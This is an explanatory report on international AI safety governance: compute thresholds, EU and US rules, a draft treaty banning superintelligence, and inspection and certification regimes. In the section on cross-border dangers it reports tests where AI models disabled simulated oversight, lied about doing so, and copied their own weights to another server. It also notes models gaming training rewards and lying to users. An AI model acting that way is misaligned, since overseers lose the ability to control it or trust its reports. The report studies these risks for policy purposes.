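# International governance regimes for frontier AI safety: treaties, compute oversight, and their gaps

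## What frontier AI is, and why its regulation is tied to computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older programs did one job, such as reading X-rays. A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. Several groups have proposed international agreements to keep these models safe, and most would do so by regulating compute, which means the computing power used to train or run AI and the chips that supply it. Some proposals would cap how much compute anyone may put into a model. Others would allow development to continue under inspection, or move it into one organisation owned by several states.

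### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. Developers produce or change the weights through a computation called training, rather than writing them by hand.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's prediction is inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which contains a broad range of information but has not been trained to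 be useful. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding it for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones. Either people or programs grade the outputs. Programs work well for mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, as happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when allowed to write more steps. Using more compute per use to get better results from a fixed model is called inference scaling.

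Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for months. Running one copy of the finished model, known as inference, may take only a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). But companies run many copies, so inference uses a lot of computing power in total. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference.

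### What a FLOP count measures

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. People often confuse this measure, which is the total number of operations in the run, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

A rule of thumb gives the total for a typical language model:

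training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 FLOP. Inference needs only the first two operations, so the model would have to process about 50 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much computation as training.

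Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick, that draws more than 25 megawatts. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months.

The number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model measures effort, and its link to the model's ability is statistical. Under "scaling laws" found by researchers, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. These laws predict much less reliably when a particular skill will appear, and a better algorithm can get more out of the same number of operations. Still, the broad relation has held over a very wide range of compute. According to figures in *Domestic frontier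 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about ten thousand times as much.

### Why regulators settled on compute

Besides skilled people, a developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published or stolen, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Trained weights can be copied just as easily. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating AI through compute on four consequences of that.

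Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they occupy buildings the size of several football fields and need large amounts of power and cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and two parties cannot use the same capacity at once. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up what each one can do. Their supply chain is also concentrated. In the early 2020s, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

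Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. They do know before a training run starts how much compute it will take, so regulators can use compute to trigger early scrutiny. The burden is fairly small if the threshold is high, because only a few firms can afford runs above it.

Compute is not always a good measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, that some data centres might be underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Their market-share figures are also several years old, and supply chains change. The argument for regulating compute is that it is easier to govern than the alternatives.

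### Two thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union has one in force under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act. A general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risk means a risk of serious effects on, for instance, public health, safety or security that can spread widely.

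The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the procedure. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, either because it is not among the most capable or for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying. If not, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The company must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the hardware against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

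Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

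The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At that rate it grows about sixtyfold in three years, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many others unless it is raised. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it.

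The American rule set the threshold ten times higher and did not last. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of training runs and share the results of their safety tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which implies that a narrow model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the computing power. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule but not finalized it when President Trump took office. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reports that he revoked the order the same day. Executive Order 14409, of 2026, introduces voluntary federal oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require licensing, according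 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

These rules have two limits that matter for any treaty modelled on them. First, neither threshold counts the compute used for inference, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out. Second, both are domestic law. The European rule applies to foreign companies only if they place a model on the European market, and an American president revoked the other rule by executive order.

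### The dangers, and why they cross borders

The people who propose international agreements are concerned about three dangers, and they think all three would cross national borders. Domestic law might be enough for dangers confined to one country.

One is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely expensive. Some experts call this implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues reason that a system would need the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the chance. Laboratory tests have found partial evidence of the first two. Models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did, and in one study a model copied what it had been told were its own weights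 to a new server. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet cause a real loss of control. But their evidence ends in December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour. They cite an estimate that the length of task agents can manage doubles every seven months, so their conclusion may soon be out of date. A system able to copy itself onto rented servers would not be confined to its developer's country, and strict rules in one country do not protect against a careless laboratory in another.

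Alignment concerns the tendency. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations it was not tested in. Untested situations matter because a system can pass every test in training and still have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing graders that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

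Misuse can happen without such a failure, because a model can do exactly what its user wants when the user wants to break into a power grid or grow a pathogen. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Model weights can be moved as easily as any other file, so a thief can take them abroad. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, cannot recall it. The harm can cross borders too, as computer viruses and epidemics do.

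Conflict between states is the danger with the least direct evidence, and the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. A government that expects the leader in AI to gain a lasting military advantage has a motive to rush and skimp on safety tests. If it is falling behind, it has a motive to sabotage or attack its rival's data centres while it still can. Domestic regulation could do harm, since a country that slows only its own companies may give its rival the lead, so it would want to know that its rival was slowing too.

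Verification lets one party check that another is keeping to an agreement without having to trust it. Sastry and colleagues observe that successful arms-control treaties often depend on verification, and that agreements become more feasible the better a state can show what it is doing. How hard verification is depends on what the agreement promises. Inspectors can count chips, but verifying that a foreign model is aligned is harder, because alignment depends on how the model will behave in circumstances nobody has tried, and models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

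The five main positions require quite different amounts of verification. The most ambitious is a ban on developing superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Belfield sketches versions of two others. One is an international agency that inspects national regulators, with access to advanced chips as the reward for compliance. The other is a joint project, led in his version by the United States and its allies, that would do the frontier training itself. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, above all of AI research done by AI.

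| Position | What it would forbid | Who would run it | What it must be able to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty against superintelligence | Development that could lead to superintelligence, chiefly training above a set limit | The signatory states, through a common agency | That nobody trains above the limit, openly or in secret |
| Development under inspection | Frontier training without notice, safety tests and oversight | National regulators, with an international agency checking them | What large data centres are computing, and whether the safety tests are sound |
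| One international body | Frontier training by anyone else | An organisation owned by several states | That no large stock of advanced chips is at work outside it |
| Pacing | Nothing at first; later, development faster than an agreed rate | Governments and AI companies | That rivals slow down too, including in research inside their companies |
| No binding global regime | Nothing worldwide; each country makes its own law | National governments and the companies themselves | Nothing across borders |

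## A treaty that stops the development of superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people. They expect that a superintelligence built with today's methods would pursue goals its makers never intended and end up disempowering or killing everyone, including people in the country where it was built. Nobody can say how close current models are to that point, either. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows the car is getting closer, and ought to brake.

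*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary, published in November by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They propose halting the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which might take decades. They think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry.

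The halt would have to be global. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### From a compute cap to a draft agreement

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21, for example by requiring outside audits. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, because Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems. They would also negotiate to set up an agency that could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

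The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* brought the demand for a ban to a much wider public in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has since gathered 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists or how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

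MIRI's drafts try to supply that machinery. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It had the same training limits as the November text but was to be run by a new international agency under a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The November text replaces this with an executive council that has two members at first, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. Scher and colleagues wanted changes to need approval from as few parties as possible, and the council to reflect who leads in AI. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees, which makes changes faster but means every other member country would have to accept changes on which it had no vote.

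### What the agreement bans and allows

No party may train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first give the coalition's technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. The developer may start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors have approved the run in writing, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

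Existing models complicate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many with public weights. States can't stop people from running the public models, but they can stop large modifications, so the agreement bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Companies could keep selling access to their existing chatbots.

The chip rule supports the training limits. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared and monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher put the limit at eight in an August 2025 talk. A lower limit is safer, but small clusters are harder to find, and even a limit of 16 may be optimistic. The treaty text gives states 120 days to bring every such cluster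 into a declared site, but registering the smallest ones is expected to take until the second year, according to an appendix.

These thresholds are low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would prohibit training either of them again. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, as of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number on purpose, because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and because they expected models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be much more capable by the time states signed a treaty. The version they presented at a 2026 conference has the same thresholds.

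They don't expect states to sign all this at once. In one hypothetical path they sketch, the United States and China first jointly declare that neither will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both start tracking chips at home. The two governments then set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits, test ways of verifying them and bring the agreement into force. Members that broke it would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres.

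The last stage of the path is the safe construction of superintelligence, so the agreement is formally a postponement. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it, and leave the details open:

- alignment researchers have spent years solving the problems they set out to solve
- experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence
- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models
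- a globally monitored project exists to do the development with due caution

They give no test for any of these. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

### How long sixteen chips would take

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so sixteen of them do about 6.4 × 10^15. From this it is easy to work out how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach each threshold:

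10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about 5 years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that the chip handles about twice as fast. Either way, someone with sixteen chips could secretly pass the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach the banned level in a day and a half, which is why the agreement puts large clusters under inspection.

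The calculation holds only as long as 10^24 FLOP produces the same capability. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
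|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

Early in the fifth year, developers could secretly train a model as capable as the ones the treaty now bans. The coalition could respond by cutting its thresholds by two-thirds each year, but it would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate to keep secret training at five years. The limit would fall from sixteen chips to five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 about six months later. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so within another year or two the coalition would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

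The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, using a separate method based on the falling price of running models on benchmarks, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracks the model trained with the least compute yet to reach each level on a capabilities index, and it depends partly on subjective weights. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in under fourteen months.

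There is also evidence that small clusters gain much less from better algorithms than large ones do. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, by the transformer, which current language models use. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

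A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If that rate applied to the treaty's thresholds, the gap between them would take eleven years to close instead of four. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, using a tiny fraction of 10^22 FLOP, and they studied only pre-training. Their result suggests that home computers are less likely to become dangerous soon, but it is less reassuring about a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP.

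Sudden jumps in progress may be a bigger worry than the average rate. The transformer alone yielded roughly two years' worth of progress, and another jump like that could come with little warning.

### Why research would have to stop too

If algorithms keep improving, a compute ceiling only delays the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to stop research that improves algorithms, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

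A compute ceiling wouldn't stop algorithmic innovation by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real compute requirements were higher. The compute needed for new innovations is more than doubling every year, so tight caps may slow research more in future than they would have in the past. But researchers with less compute would probably learn to use it more carefully.

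The agreement would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The coalition's technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think tracking many of these researchers is feasible, because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The list of approved techniques would also help detect violations, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would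 suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Proponents of such a treaty point to precedents in nuclear law. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The question came up in a 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Nuclear secrets also came mostly from state programmes, whereas companies and universities in many countries already know how to do AI research.

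Scher said in the talk that verifying the research ban is one of the plan's weak points. A large secret project would need many researchers and chips, and intelligence agencies would probably notice it. A handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware might escape notice. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research, because of political and practical obstacles. Inspectors can count chips but not research ideas. This is a serious problem for the whole agreement, because the chip limits stay meaningful for only a few years unless the research ban works.

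### The claim that alignment will come too late

Scher and colleagues believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They cite the behaviour of current models. Users can still write prompts that get around safeguards. Models find ways to earn their training rewards without doing the task, and they sometimes lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that if companies can't fix these problems, they are unlikely to fix harder ones that appear only in more capable systems, where a failure could be irreversible.

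This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how long better ones would take to develop. Scher and colleagues say they aim only to show that success is far from guaranteed, not to defend the claim in full. That may be enough for their case, which rests on a risk of around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

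Some companies hope that AI systems will do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough to solve it may already be dangerous. People would also have to trust research done by systems that might be misaligned.

If the hardest safety problems appear only in systems more capable than today's, a long halt would require researchers to solve them without any such system to study. The technical body may permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, but an exception broad enough to let researchers study dangerous systems would also let them build some.

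### Why not pause later?

A government might accept all this and still prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that by then the government may have lost the ability to act.

Once a dangerous model exists, a government could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival, because developers make many copies of the weights during ordinary training and the weights of the top open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Preventing the training would be far easier, because training a model takes many more chips than running it. Other changes are also hard to undo. Nobody can unpublish an algorithm, and chips become harder to track as more countries and small buyers acquire them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

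Barnett treats some obstacles as reversible. For example, states that refuse inspections today could later agree to them. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

The argument strongly supports the claim that waiting has drawbacks, but its support for halting now is weaker. Barnett himself says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. In the 2026 paper, he also recommends much milder measures than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor how chips are used. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near could support all of these measures.

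The argument may also count against the draft agreement. The draft lets existing models keep running, based on a judgement from August 2025 that they could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Barnett wrote in August 2026 that companies were racing to automate AI research. If some existing model can already do much of that research, a ban on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control what models are used for.

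### Judging models under a ban

A fixed ceiling on training compute seems to spare governments from having to assess a model's goals, which nobody knows how to do. An inspector can instead check whether a training run used more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but they used compute as a substitute, as European and American regulators did.

The agreement reduces the number of such judgements but doesn't eliminate them. The technical body can pause a run if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can exempt larger runs, such as those for medical technology or self-driving cars, if its director considers them safe. It also tests models trained under the ceiling to see whether the ceiling should be lowered. A mistake in any of these decisions would probably matter less than a mistake about a frontier model, because most of the models involved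 would be less capable.

Ending the halt requires someone to decide that a superintelligence nobody has yet built will be safe. The ban gives more time to prepare, but it doesn't make that decision any easier.

### Costs and political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has drawbacks. The world would forgo whatever benefits more capable AI could have brought, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. They also concede that the agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the current course creates more.

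The economic stakes are far larger than they were for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty cited as a precedent, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher put the market for those chemicals at about $10 billion at the time and compared it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company's shares. He guessed that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals was.

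Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI argues that political will for many policies was missing until it suddenly appeared, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could create it here too. That is possible, and a ready treaty text would be useful if it happened. But this approach depends on the alarm coming before anyone trains a model that the agreement could no longer contain.

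## A treaty that permits development under inspection

A halt would require governments to give up more capable AI before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Other proposals would let companies keep training frontier models as long as outside inspectors judge the risks acceptable. Governments could sign such a treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that doubts the danger would expect inspectors to find no reason to stop its companies, while a more worried government would gain a way to stop a dangerous project.

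### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a donation-funded research group, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out its provisions the following March in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They think the treaty needs both the United States and China as members and should ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

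The treaty starts with a compute threshold, above which developers come under oversight. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and they leave the choice of number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models.

The institutes would also revise the threshold, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Lowering it as algorithms improve would keep it tied to a fixed level of danger, but it would cover more developers every year. Belfield expects regulators to raise their threshold over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models, which would let other developers reach last year's frontier without oversight. Lowering the threshold makes more sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but the regulatory burden would no longer be small, which was what made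 compute thresholds attractive in the first place.

Developers above the threshold would face audits of three things: the model, their information security and their governance.

The model audit consists of evaluations, which test for abilities such as hacking, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Public bodies would do at least some of this work during development, at intervals the institutes approve. These bodies would need more access than ordinary users, possibly including the weights and the ability to train the model further. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.

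The security audit checks whether someone could steal the model. This matters more under this treaty than under a ban, because the treaty allows dangerous models to exist and a thief could use one without being inspected. Belfield cites a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with five levels of security. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against governments requires the fourth or fifth level.

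The governance audit covers how the company manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for putting safety first in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, assesses safety culture by reading documents and interviewing staff. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, since similar audits are already routine in other high-risk industries.

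To find developers who never come forward, the treaty would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses. Governments would also track chip sales and inspect data centres. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and in-chip monitoring devices the least feasible.

If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development stops. Scholefield and colleagues call this an authority to pause development, but the institutes would only make the finding, and governments would enforce it. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory, whereas some other proposals would let one train models that nobody else may.

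The provisions do not settle what happens when testing is inconclusive. They call for the institutes to be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, but they trigger the pause when the institutes determine that it does. Testers will often be unable to show either. The treaty could work much like a ban if doubt is enough to stop development, but it could change very little if development continues until someone proves danger.

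It is also unclear whose verdict counts. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China and the United States would then each rely on the other's officials to judge the other's companies. The outline has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them.

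### An agency for AI and a treaty for chips

Belfield's plan offers more to governments that join. It begins with national rules that require companies to report large training runs and submit their models for testing. An International AI Agency would make these rules consistent across countries and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and help members share the technology's benefits.

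Belfield proposes building up the agency gradually. The safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at international summits. The agency could then check whether companies had published what they promised, which requires no access to their data centres. Later it might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, where a late reply could mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. On-site inspections would come last.

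Agreeing on inspection rules could take a long time. The IAEA opened in 1957 but didn't have a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years later. An AI agency that opened in 2027 and took as long would have its rules in about 2040.

The agency's leverage would come from a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy them again. Belfield models this on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which makes exports of nuclear material and processing equipment conditional on IAEA safeguards.

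There are good reasons to think this could work. Few countries need to take part, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rule would barely affect ordinary electronics, since these chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. A country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. The supplying states would also want to enforce the rule themselves, to stop any country from becoming a "compute haven" that attracts business with lax regulation, as tax havens do.

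Belfield also lists drawbacks. States without access would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find ways to train models with less compute. Large buyers that lack strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the condition. The plan also depends on progress continuing to require ever larger training runs. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

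The biggest weakness is that China may not join. Belfield expects it to stay outside the agency because of rivalry with the United States, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to existing export controls. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which a plain export ban doesn't. But if China declined, the agency would be inspecting American and allied companies while their main competitors worked without inspection. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids this problem only by requiring China to join.

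### Certifying states instead of companies

An international body can supervise an industry without inspecting companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range of options, from states reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to outside audits of their regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) recommend audits. Their International AI Organization would certify that a country has adequate rules and enforces them, and the country's own regulator would regulate the companies.

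Aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's air safety system and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of the international standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

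For AI, certified states would ban imports of goods that uncertified countries had made using AI, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a similar "club approach" and compares it to banking, where a country's access to the American system depends on its compliance with international anti-money-laundering rules. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with a trade component did better.

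Punishing a violator usually also hurts the country that does it, so each government prefers to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that went on trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the restrictions could become voluntary or collapse.

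The scheme in Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* could begin with a few major players and use trade to draw in the rest. Small countries without the expertise to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Under one version of the standards, each country would license models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The draft treaty against superintelligence bans training outright at 10^24 FLOP, but these standards would only require developers to get permission.

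The data-centre limit is quite loose. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

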